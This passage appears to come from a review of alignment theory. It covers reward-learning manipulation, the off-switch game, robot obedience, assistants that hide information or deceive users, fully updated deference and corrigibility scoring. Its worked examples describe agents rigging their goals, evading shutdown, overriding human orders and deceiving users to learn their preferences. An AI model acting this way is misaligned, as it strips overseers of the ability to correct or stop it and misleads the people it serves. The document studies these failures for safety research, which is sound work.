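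Σ_h P(*h* | π) × Σ_R P(*R* | *h*) × *R* has the same value for every π

This has to hold from every point in the history onwards. If it fails, the process is riggable. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, so that its history merely helps it to find out which one that is:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

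In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. But suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both functions, the child will ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. The child accepts a certain loss under both reward functions (9 instead of 10 for banker, 0 instead of 1 for doctor) in order to end up with the easier one.

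Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this. But for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make one.

An agent with an unriggable process can still misbehave, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that its goal becomes for its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

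They also trained simple agents in a small grid containing both parents, some money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent that hadn't asked gave the two goals equal weight, so it valued the money at 5. It learned to take the money without asking either parent, expecting a total reward of 4.9. Under the correct reward function, the doctor's, it earned −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

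The proposed remedy is to define the goal by a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own. If its goal is instead the reward that somebody *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put a message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what the person would have written. In the grid, the goal became whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, and the agent then went directly for the stethoscope.

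The remedy requires designers to choose the counterfactual and define things like "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to exclude steering must give up some of their freedom to correct the process later. An uninfluenceable process also doesn't guarantee a sensible goal. Another of their theorems shows that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. Some uninfluenceable process must therefore lead to the same behaviour as the process of the chess player who loses on purpose. The conditions stop an agent from pushing its learning towards a convenient goal, but the designers still have to specify P(*R* | μ) correctly, which is the link between facts about the world and what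 people want.

### What an assistance game settles in advance

In an assistance game, the human's preferences θ are fixed before anyone moves, and the robot cannot change them. If the robot uses one consistent model to infer θ from her behaviour, its learning process is therefore uninfluenceable.

Armstrong argued in his 2016 post that such a robot would still manipulate people, for instance by forcing someone to confirm a reward function that is easy to maximise. A commenter answered with an example. The robot assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin, which would make a dose worth 5 to her, and 60% to her disliking it, which would make the dose worth −5. It expects her to report her preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has had a dose. Giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and yields no extra information, so the robot doesn't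 do it. The robot may be quite wrong about what she would say after a dose, but because it doesn't expect the drug to change her answer, it has no reason to use the drug to manipulate that answer.

The result changes if the robot has two models that disagree. Suppose a separate, more accurate model predicts that anyone given heroin will say she likes it, while the robot still treats such statements as 80% reliable. The robot then predicts that after a dose it will be 73% sure that she likes heroin, and it values the dose at about 2.3. Christiano called this an unusual design and said he couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that manipulates people the way Armstrong feared.

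Armstrong replied that he didn't have two conflicting models in mind. A robot that assumes people are always rational could conclude that someone who asks for more heroin after a forced dose must like heroin when somebody forces it on her. Christiano seems to be right about the incentive, since a robot with that one assumption doesn't expect to change her mind because it believes from the start that she likes being forced. But she still gets the heroin, so the lack of incentive protects her only to the extent that the robot's model of people is accurate. That protection also disappears if designers build the part that predicts people separately from the part that interprets them.

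### When the agent can change what people want

Real preferences change after the first move. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences shift with age, hunger and habit, and that asking people about their preferences can alter them. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows for some of this by letting θ vary between rounds. A robot whose actions help change θ faces a harder problem than one that only has to track the changes, because it may benefit from the change.

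*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies that situation. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each step of showing them is worth −100 by his original preferences and 100 by his new ones. If the system scores every step by the preferences Bob has at that moment, three steps add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him and keep going. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they add up each user's engagement as it occurs.

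If the system instead scores everything by Bob's initial preferences, as an assistance game with a fixed θ would, it leaves the original Bob alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he drifts away. Retraining it on his later preferences may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences doesn't remove every incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though each step as a poet scores −10 by the preferences he has by then. Fixing the utility function at the start removes the incentive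 to replace a person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy, but the system can still change them as a by-product of giving her what she first wanted.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each. Judging everything by the person's final preferences gives the system the most freedom, since it can ignore whatever she thought beforehand. They liken this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people compare finished answers, and which may reward flattery or hiding information. Shortening the period over which the system plans would remove the incentive to convert Bob, but a short-sighted system still has other incentives to influence people. For example, it may offer clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but reduces trust later.

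Designers also cannot always tell from the model which influence to forbid. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If Bob hated exercise until somebody got him to try it, most people would call the influence help, even though the model is the same. To avoid having to decide, they propose accepting a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This standard allows influence that the person would welcome under all of those preferences, but when the preferences conflict sharply it may allow only inaction, as it does for Bob.

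## Does uncertainty about human preferences make an agent defer to people?

A person who can switch a machine off can stop it from acting on a mistaken belief about what she wants, if the machine lets her. A robot with a fixed goal often has a reason not to let her. For example, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once it's switched off, so disabling the switch serves its goal even if it puts no value on its own survival. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether that reason disappears when the robot's goal is to serve a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

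### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, which has utility U for the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff.

| The robot's move | Payoff if she would let it go ahead | Payoff if she would switch it off |
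| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus the expected utility of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her. A rational human does so exactly when U is at least zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative. Compared with acting at once, deferring replaces every loss with a zero. Compared with switching itself off, it adds every gain. Δ is the smaller of these two improvements:

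Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, since her decision gives the robot free information about whether U is positive or negative.

Neth repeats an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), in which an assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every utility between −40 and 60 equally likely for the booking, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob defers, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. In the other 40% of cases, she rejects it and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking outright, because the booking has a 40% chance of being bad for Alice, and rejecting it then saves her an average loss of 20.

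Rob doesn't need much doubt for deferring to be the better choice. Suppose the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, although it gains only 0.5.

Rob gains by deferring because Alice's decision depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If the switch instead left Rob running at random, with a fixed probability *p*, deferring would be worth *p* × E[U]. That is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so Rob would gain nothing by leaving the switch connected. Rob also has to be uncertain about U, because a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to a rational human and loses by deferring to one who might make the wrong choice.

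### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show him a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about where to go, and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a problem with its driving or respond sensibly to one.

To study cases between the toddler and the perfectly rational adult, they use a noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot go ahead with probability

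π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β is the inverse of the confidence α in Ramachandran and Amir's model, so she is rational at β = 0 and noisier as β grows. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is about the action. E[π′(U)] measures how responsive the human is, meaning how much more likely she becomes to let the robot go ahead when the action gets slightly better for her, averaged over the robot's beliefs about U. It is zero for a person who presses the switch at random. The size of the mean, |μ|, measures how strongly the robot favours its best guess, which is to act if μ is positive and to switch itself off if μ is negative. P(correction) is the probability that she overrides that guess. The product |μ| × P(correction) is what the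 robot would expect to lose if her corrections had nothing to do with U.

The table applies the formula to a normal distribution with the same mean (10) and standard deviation (about 29) as Rob's first belief about the hotel. The results are rounded.

| Noise β | How often Alice approves a hotel worth 50 to her | σ² × E[π′(U)] | μ × P(correction) | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 10.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
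| 10 | 99% | 9.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 62% | 2.0 | 4.8 | −2.7 |

At β = 100, Alice is still more likely to be right than wrong, but the bad bookings she would stop don't make up for the good ones she would reject, so Rob does better to book without asking.

Making a robot as uncertain as possible, to increase the σ² in the first term, can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that serves customers with different preferences and gets a noisy indication of what each one wants. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty was exactly what Bayes' rule would give. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value, because a robot that has discarded information about its customer is worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

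### How small an error removes the incentive

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a simpler model of human error, in which the human picks the better option with a fixed probability *p*. The justification is that any kind of irrationality amounts to some probability of choosing badly. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) compares this probability with the robot's confidence in its own judgement. The robot then has to decide whether to trust the human's judgement or its own, as the delivery robot did with its user's answers about the address.

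In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth shows how little error it takes to change Rob's mind when Rob is already confident. He returns to the hotel with a utility between −10 and 90, and supposes that Alice's signal is misleading with probability ε. She may be lying or deceiving herself, or a bad connection may turn her "no" into a "yes". If she rejects the hotel, the payoff is 0 whether or not she meant it. That leaves two cases to add up:

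- Alice would like the hotel and approves it: 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 = 40.5 − 40.5ε
- Alice would dislike the hotel but approves it: 0.1 × ε × (−5) = −0.5ε

Deferring is therefore worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking outright is worth 40, so the two are equal when ε = 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Alice's signal is wrong more often than that, Rob maximises expected utility by booking without asking.

With the first range, from −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε for deferring and 10 for booking, so Rob would stop asking only if Alice's signal were wrong more than 31% of the time. So the error Rob can tolerate shrinks as its confidence grows. Neth notes that one can construct an example like his for any error rate above zero by making Rob confident enough.

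The figure of 1.2% also depends on which decisions Alice gets wrong, so a robot needs to know when people tend to make mistakes as well as how often. Neth's Alice is as likely to send the wrong signal about a hotel she would love as about one she hardly cares about. If she is noisily rational with β = 1 instead, she makes the wrong choice about 1.4% of the time, but almost always about hotels whose value to her is close to zero. Deferring then still gains about 0.48 of the original 0.5. Neth's calculation better fits mistakes caused by a bad connection or a habit of saying no, which would affect important and unimportant decisions alike.

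Rob turns down free information in Neth's example, which may seem odd because the example satisfies all the conditions of Good's theorem. Neth explains this by distinguishing deferring from learning. If Rob learns what Alice says before choosing, it can still choose either option, whereas if it defers, it has to do what she says.

At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Suppose that Rob could instead hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself. After a "no", it would think there was about an 84% chance that she really dislikes the hotel. But a wrong booking loses only 5 on average and a right one gains 45, so booking would still have an expected utility of about 2.8. Rob would book whatever she said, so hearing her answer would leave its expected utility at 40.

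### Should a robot obey a mistaken order?

Perhaps Rob is right not to defer. If Alice's "no" is more likely to make her miss a good hotel than to save her from a bad one, a robot that obeys it serves her less well. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) work out this argument for a robot that receives a series of orders. They write that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

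In Milli and colleagues' model, the human knows her preferences and gives the robot an order at each step. The robot has to infer her preferences from her orders and decide whether to follow each one. A robot that always obeys can't do better than her own decisions. The best robot takes the action with the highest expected utility given all her orders so far. They prove that this robot never does worse in expectation than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human is rational. As its estimate of her preferences improves, the best robot comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones. A more error-prone human has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants.

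These results assume that the robot's model is right. Neth accepts that Rob's refusal to defer looks sensible to an outsider if Rob's prior is reasonable. But with a strange prior, the same reasoning can lead Rob to override Alice when she is right. People wanted robots that defer partly because designers can't be trusted to write down the correct reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think the correct prior is any easier to write down. He imagines a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and has some doubt that people would report their preferences accurately, it may go ahead without asking. Neth adds that deferring nearly all the time isn't enough, because a single failure to defer could be catastrophic.

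Milli and colleagues studied what happens when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a user orders a delivery robot to bring a parcel at one o'clock because that is the only time she will be at home. The robot can come at noon, one or two, and models her as caring only about how early or late the parcel arrives. Under that model, noon is best if she prefers an early delivery and two is best if she prefers a late one, so no preference makes one o'clock the best choice. The robot concludes that she made a mistake and disobeys.

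In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to give a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

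They also recommend estimating preferences by *maximum likelihood*, which means the robot ignores its prior and picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. With suitable limits on the size of its estimates, this robot obeys her first order whenever some preferences in its model could justify it. Misjudging how noisily rational she is doesn't change its actions, because the error scales all its estimated preferences by the same factor. The same error can change what the ideal Bayesian robot does, because that robot uses her assumed noisiness to decide how much weight to give her orders relative to its prior.

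The maximum likelihood robot readily obeys a first order, which gives it a way to check its own model. In one test, the robot obeyed ten orders and worked out whether it would have obeyed each one if it had seen no others. If it would have disobeyed too many, it took this as a sign that its model was missing something and kept obeying. It did better than the unmodified maximum likelihood robot when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

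Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. This also seems a sensible reply to Neth, although it gives up the original hope that uncertainty alone would make a robot defer. Something besides uncertainty has to push the robot towards obedience. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight, and the moves in the off-switch game are a special case of these. The agent's reasons for asking come from rewards it has learned rather than from uncertainty about what the human wants, so the designers have to get those rewards right.

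### When the human and the machine know different things

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on how well calibrated the robot's uncertainty is and on where it gets its information.

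Whether the agent defers also depends on what the human can see. In the original game, she knows everything relevant that the robot knows, but an AI system may be able to inspect far more data than the person supervising it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) allows each side to know things that the other doesn't. In this version, the best joint plan can require the robot to bypass the human, even when she is perfectly rational and both sides want the same outcome.

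In the main example, an assistant has code that will delete files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code is meant for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table shows what running it is worth.

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
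| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 says no, because running the code has an average payoff of −1 for her, while a user with version 2.0 says yes, because the average is 2. The expected payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user can work out that a question means new code, so she says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. This still avoids the crash worth −5, and the assistant also gets the 3 from running old code on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal plan, so an assistant that always deferred would serve the user less well.

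If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the two can do as well as possible with an assistant that always defers. The assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can nevertheless make an assistant defer less.

A variant of the example adds a version 1.1 and changes the payoffs. When the user knows only whether her version begins with 1 or 2, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, which gives an expected payoff of 1. When she knows the full version number, the assistant does better to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets them avoid the one very costly combination and run the code in all the others, but only if she can infer from being asked which type of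 code the assistant has. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

Letting the assistant send messages solves this problem if it can tell the human everything it has observed, but more limited communication can make it defer less. In another of their examples, the assistant may see one of three things. Without messages, its best policy is always to defer, which gives an expected payoff of 7.5. With two possible messages, it does better if it defers only in the first two cases, telling the human which one it has seen, and acts alone in the third. If it also deferred in the third, the human might confuse that case with one of the others, and her mistakes would greatly reduce the payoff.

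The payoff rises to 9.75, but the first two cases can be arbitrarily rare, so an assistant that always deferred before may now almost never defer. With a third message, it can tell her everything and go back to always deferring, which raises the payoff to 10.25 (calculated from their payoffs).

These plans rely on the user to work out what it means when the assistant asks her something, which may be too much to expect of real people. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a user who infers nothing from being asked. Giving her more information can still make the assistant defer less, and in this case it can also lower the expected payoff.

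All these examples assume that the assistant bypasses the human for her own good, so it is less obvious why anyone should object. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. This is a serious worry for a safety device, since people want an off switch partly in case the machine is maximising the wrong thing. However, the examples have only one round and asking does not reduce the payoff, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

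### Assistants that hide information

An assistant can defer to a person's decision and still control what she sees before she makes it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares her goals would ever hide something from her. They define observation interference as giving her less information when the assistant could have given her more with the same effect on the world, and they find three reasons why it might do so.

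An assistant may hide information from a user because it has no other way to tell her what it knows. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Some won't work with the rest of her system, but only the assistant knows which. It can remove entries from the list but can't send her a message, so its best option is to remove the incompatible versions. She can then install any version that remains.

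If she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she can't do from the full list. She would lose information only if she thought that the assistant had removed entries at random. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, provided that one takes into account what she can infer from the assistant's policy. If the assistant has no private information, or can tell her all of it, it doesn't need to remove anything even when one judges each action separately.

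A second reason is that the human makes mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a short summary that identifies the better setting, or a full manual that also gives the difference in value. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, the summary gives her a choice between 0 and an average of 4, and her expected utility is about 3.93. With the manual, she sometimes learns that the better setting is worth only 1, and is then more likely to choose the worse one by mistake. Her expected utility with the manual is about 3.86, so an assistant that maximizes her expected utility shows her the summary.

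Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing one of five products, where the human knew part of each product's value and the assistant could have information about some of the rest. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her, even though it had less information than she did. When she chose more reliably, the assistant could still convey its information by hiding products, but hiding too many wasted hers. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing.

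The third reason an assistant might deceive a user is to learn what she prefers. A user is choosing between two computers on which to run a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about who made the processors. Both computers use ordinary processors, so her choice would show only which manufacturer she prefers. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types for her, so it can make one of the computers look as though it has graphics chips and see which one she picks. If she simply picks the computer she likes better, this deception is the assistant's best policy, because what it learns is worth more to her than a slightly better choice now.

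An assistant could ask a person what she wants instead of learning it by interfering with what she sees. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the two can exchange messages freely, the best policy doesn't require any interference. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time and effort and the two will sometimes misunderstand each other. An assistant that makes many decisions for her can't ask about every one, so it may have a reason to arrange what she sees in order to learn what she wants.

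## Does the agent stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more?

A robot in the off-switch game chooses once, but a robot that serves someone for years keeps learning about them and gains less from deferring as its uncertainty shrinks. Suppose Rob, the assistant that may book a hotel for Alice, has an average estimate of the hotel's value to her that stays at 10 while the standard deviation of its belief falls from about 29 to 0. The table gives Rob's incentive to defer at each stage, calculated for a normal distribution.

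| Standard deviation of Rob's belief | Incentive to defer if Alice is rational | Incentive to defer if Alice is noisily rational (β = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.7 |

In the last row, Rob knows the hotel is worth 10, and a noisily rational Alice would still reject it 27% of the time.

The best robot in Milli and colleagues' model changes in a similar way, eventually following only the best orders. If a person gives the best order 80% of the time, the robot ends up disobeying about one order in five.

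### The option of watching first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this a basic flaw in the plan to make machines deferential through uncertainty, and calls it the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the argument with an AI that weighs three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

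The delivery robot can stand in for Alexander's AI. Suppose it thinks the user wants her parcel at home, at the office or at a neighbour's, each with probability 1/3. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1 to her, and delivering it anywhere else is worth 0. The robot also believes that if she switches it off, she will carry the parcel to the right place herself, which is worth only 0.7 to her because it takes effort.

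The robot sets off for her house, and she reaches for the switch. The robot takes this as strong evidence that she doesn't want the parcel at home, which leaves two places, each with probability 1/2.

| What the robot does next | Expected utility by its own beliefs |
| --- | --- |
| Continue to the house | 0 |
| Guess between the office and the neighbour | 0.5 |
| Let her switch it off | 0.7 |
| Avoid the switch, find out where she wants the parcel, and take it there | 1, minus the cost of finding out |

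Without the option in the last row, the robot accepts being switched off. Accepting becomes more attractive as the number of candidates grows, because a guess among a thousand is worth very little, and people who are even slightly good at pursuing their own goals will do better. But the option in the last row beats the others unless finding out lowers its value by more than 0.3. Even if the robot expects to identify the right place only 90% of the time, and finding out lowers the value by 0.1, it gets 0.8 by staying on.

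The robot makes this choice before it has learned anything. It only needs to expect that it will learn, and that being switched off would stop it from using what it learns. The value of information therefore gives it a reason to stay on as well as a reason to ask. Its deference weakens while it is still very uncertain, long before its incentive to ask has shrunk as in Rob's case.

This does no harm if the parcel reaches the right place. It is dangerous if the user reached for the switch for a reason that none of the robot's candidates represents. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its programmers tell it to let them shut it down, since whatever they do with the universe will at least be in the right colour. The AI asks them their favourite colour, and once they answer "red", it has no further use for them. According to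 Yudkowsky, such an agent would also resist correction of its learning rule, since a corrected rule would lead it to a goal that looks wrong by its present one.

### Making people harder to read

The agent accepts shutdown because it believes that people, left to themselves, act well according to the true utility function. A designer therefore can't easily remove the last option by making the agent believe that it can't learn anything by watching them. For example, if the user would carry the parcel to whichever place is right, her office or the neighbour, the robot can find out which is right by seeing where she goes.

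Her behaviour could be good but uninformative if she did the same thing whatever her preference. Suppose she would put the parcel in a locker halfway between the two places, which is worth 0.7 either way. The robot would then learn nothing by watching her. But it could take the parcel to the locker itself, and a capable robot could probably find a better compromise, so it still has no reason to let her take over.

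The remaining possibility is that the robot believes her behaviour has nothing to do with the true utility function. It then can't learn from her or expect her to do better than it would, so it has no reason to defer and acts on its average utility function.

### Is it a problem if the agent is right?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, says in the comments on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that he doesn't find the problem very compelling. If the agent's prior includes the true utility function and the agent reads the evidence correctly, he thinks the agent can maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. He calls such an agent "aligned but not corrigible" (a *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or switch it off).

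Shah objects to relying on uncertainty because designers can't guarantee either condition. It's hard to write a prior that is sure to include the truth, and the rule that turns observations into evidence about utility is "arbitrary and not a fact about the world". Michael Cohen, who wrote the post, thought the second problem might be solvable, but added that the agent must have a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops learning much. He suggested that the evidence may have to be enough to identify the best policy. Shah thought this was too strict, since a household robot can serve its owner well without ever working out the optimal cleaning schedule.

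Hadfield-Menell took a similar position when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast and asked what happens once a system has learned all it can from human behaviour. He said that nobody needs an off switch if the designers set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty is really gone. He was less comfortable with the question's assumption, and said it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational maximisers in the limit. He expects the design of future systems to be as much about managing goals as about achieving them. Such systems would be different from the kind the argument is about, so his expectation doesn't solve the problem for that kind.

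Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, defends them more directly in his replies to Astral Codex Ten. He objects that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything people actually want. An agent with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

Russell also points out that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the reasoning of the off-switch game applies to it. If the robot might be using scarce resources or blocking train tracks while it watches, it can't be sure that people would approve, so it should propose the plan and let them decide. If it knows that watching is harmless, he suggests, there is no problem.

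This is a good answer for a robot that regards the user as rational. The robot calculates that she gains more by leaving it on, so if she still reaches for the switch, it should conclude that it has missed something. But a robot that expects people to make mistakes can also conclude that she has misjudged the plan. The more confident it is in the plan, the more plausible that explanation becomes, and it gets the same result as Rob in the right-hand column of the first table.

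Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when it expects to find no more evidence worth having, which can happen well before it is certain. The agent can also foresee this point and will protect itself so that it reaches it. He thinks any learning rule anyone can state today would have led the agent far from human values by then.

Russell is more optimistic about such errors. He argues that if the prior excludes the true function but includes one that gives people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they are still much better off than they would be on their own. That is true, but he measures the error by how much people lose, so he assumes the agent will end up with a function it can maximise without people losing much. Yudkowsky denies that assumption. Alexander, who declined to pick a winner, says the dispute is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human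 utility that nobody can correct.

On this reading, fully updated deference removes a safeguard against errors in the prior and the human model, without adding a new error to the agent's beliefs. Shah is right that an agent without such errors doesn't need the safeguard. But designers worry about the off switch mainly because they aren't confident that their agent is free of these errors, and in that case they can't count on the agent's uncertainty to keep the switch working.

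### How quickly does learning run out?

If an agent took centuries to learn what it could, people might have time to find its mistakes. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* claims that the expected information gain goes to zero "pretty fast". Shah pointed out that the theorem it cites covers only the limit, not the speed. Cohen replied that he believed the sum of the expected gains over all time steps was finite, which would make the gain at step *t* fall faster than 1/*t*.

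There is good support for the claim that an agent's expected information gains have a finite sum. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. If its prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its expected gain and its probability of exploring both go to zero. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) bounds the sum of an agent's expected information gains by the entropy of its prior. For a robot with three equally likely addresses, the entropy is about 1.58 bits, so by its own beliefs it should expect no more than 158 occasions on which it stands to learn at least 0.01 bits.

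However, a finite total doesn't guarantee that the expected gain each day is smaller than 1/*t*. Suppose an agent expects to learn about its user only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, gaining 1 bit on the first day and half as much each time after that. The total is 2 bits, yet the expected gain on each of those days is exactly 1/*t*. Cohen's conclusion needs the gain to shrink steadily, as it tends to when evidence arrives evenly. For example, a robot that starts out 60% confident in one of two addresses and hears independent answers that are right 80% of the time expects 0.27 bits from the first answer, 0.18 from the second and 0.13 from the third. But evidence about what people want can arrive unevenly, so an agent might expect to learn almost nothing in an ordinary month and a great deal in the month its user has a child.

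The bound also assumes that what people want stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if preferences can drift, an agent may never run out of things to learn. He also thinks an agent may do best to stop learning before it knows everything, because working out what they want takes people time and mental effort. Neither point is enough to restore deference. An agent can track a person's changing preferences by watching her without letting her switch it off, and an agent that stops asking because answering takes too much effort will act on what it has already learned.

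An expected gain of zero also doesn't show that the agent has found the truth. If the forms came with "office" already ticked, the delivery robot would, after seeing enough of them, expect to learn almost nothing from the next one, no matter how many of its parcels should have gone to people's homes.

### Deference as an objective of its own

To keep an agent deferring after it expects to learn nothing more, a designer can reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The deference score is 1 if the assistant proposes an action and waits for a human decision, and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off.

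The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the scores, and the weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on the lower scores can make up for a failure to wait. If usefulness ranges from −1 to 1 and an irreversible act scores −1 on the fourth measure, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without permission then costs the assistant 14 points. The most it could gain in return is 8 points on truthfulness, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on usefulness, or 13 in all. (It can't gain anything on the second score, because waiting leaves the switch usable.)

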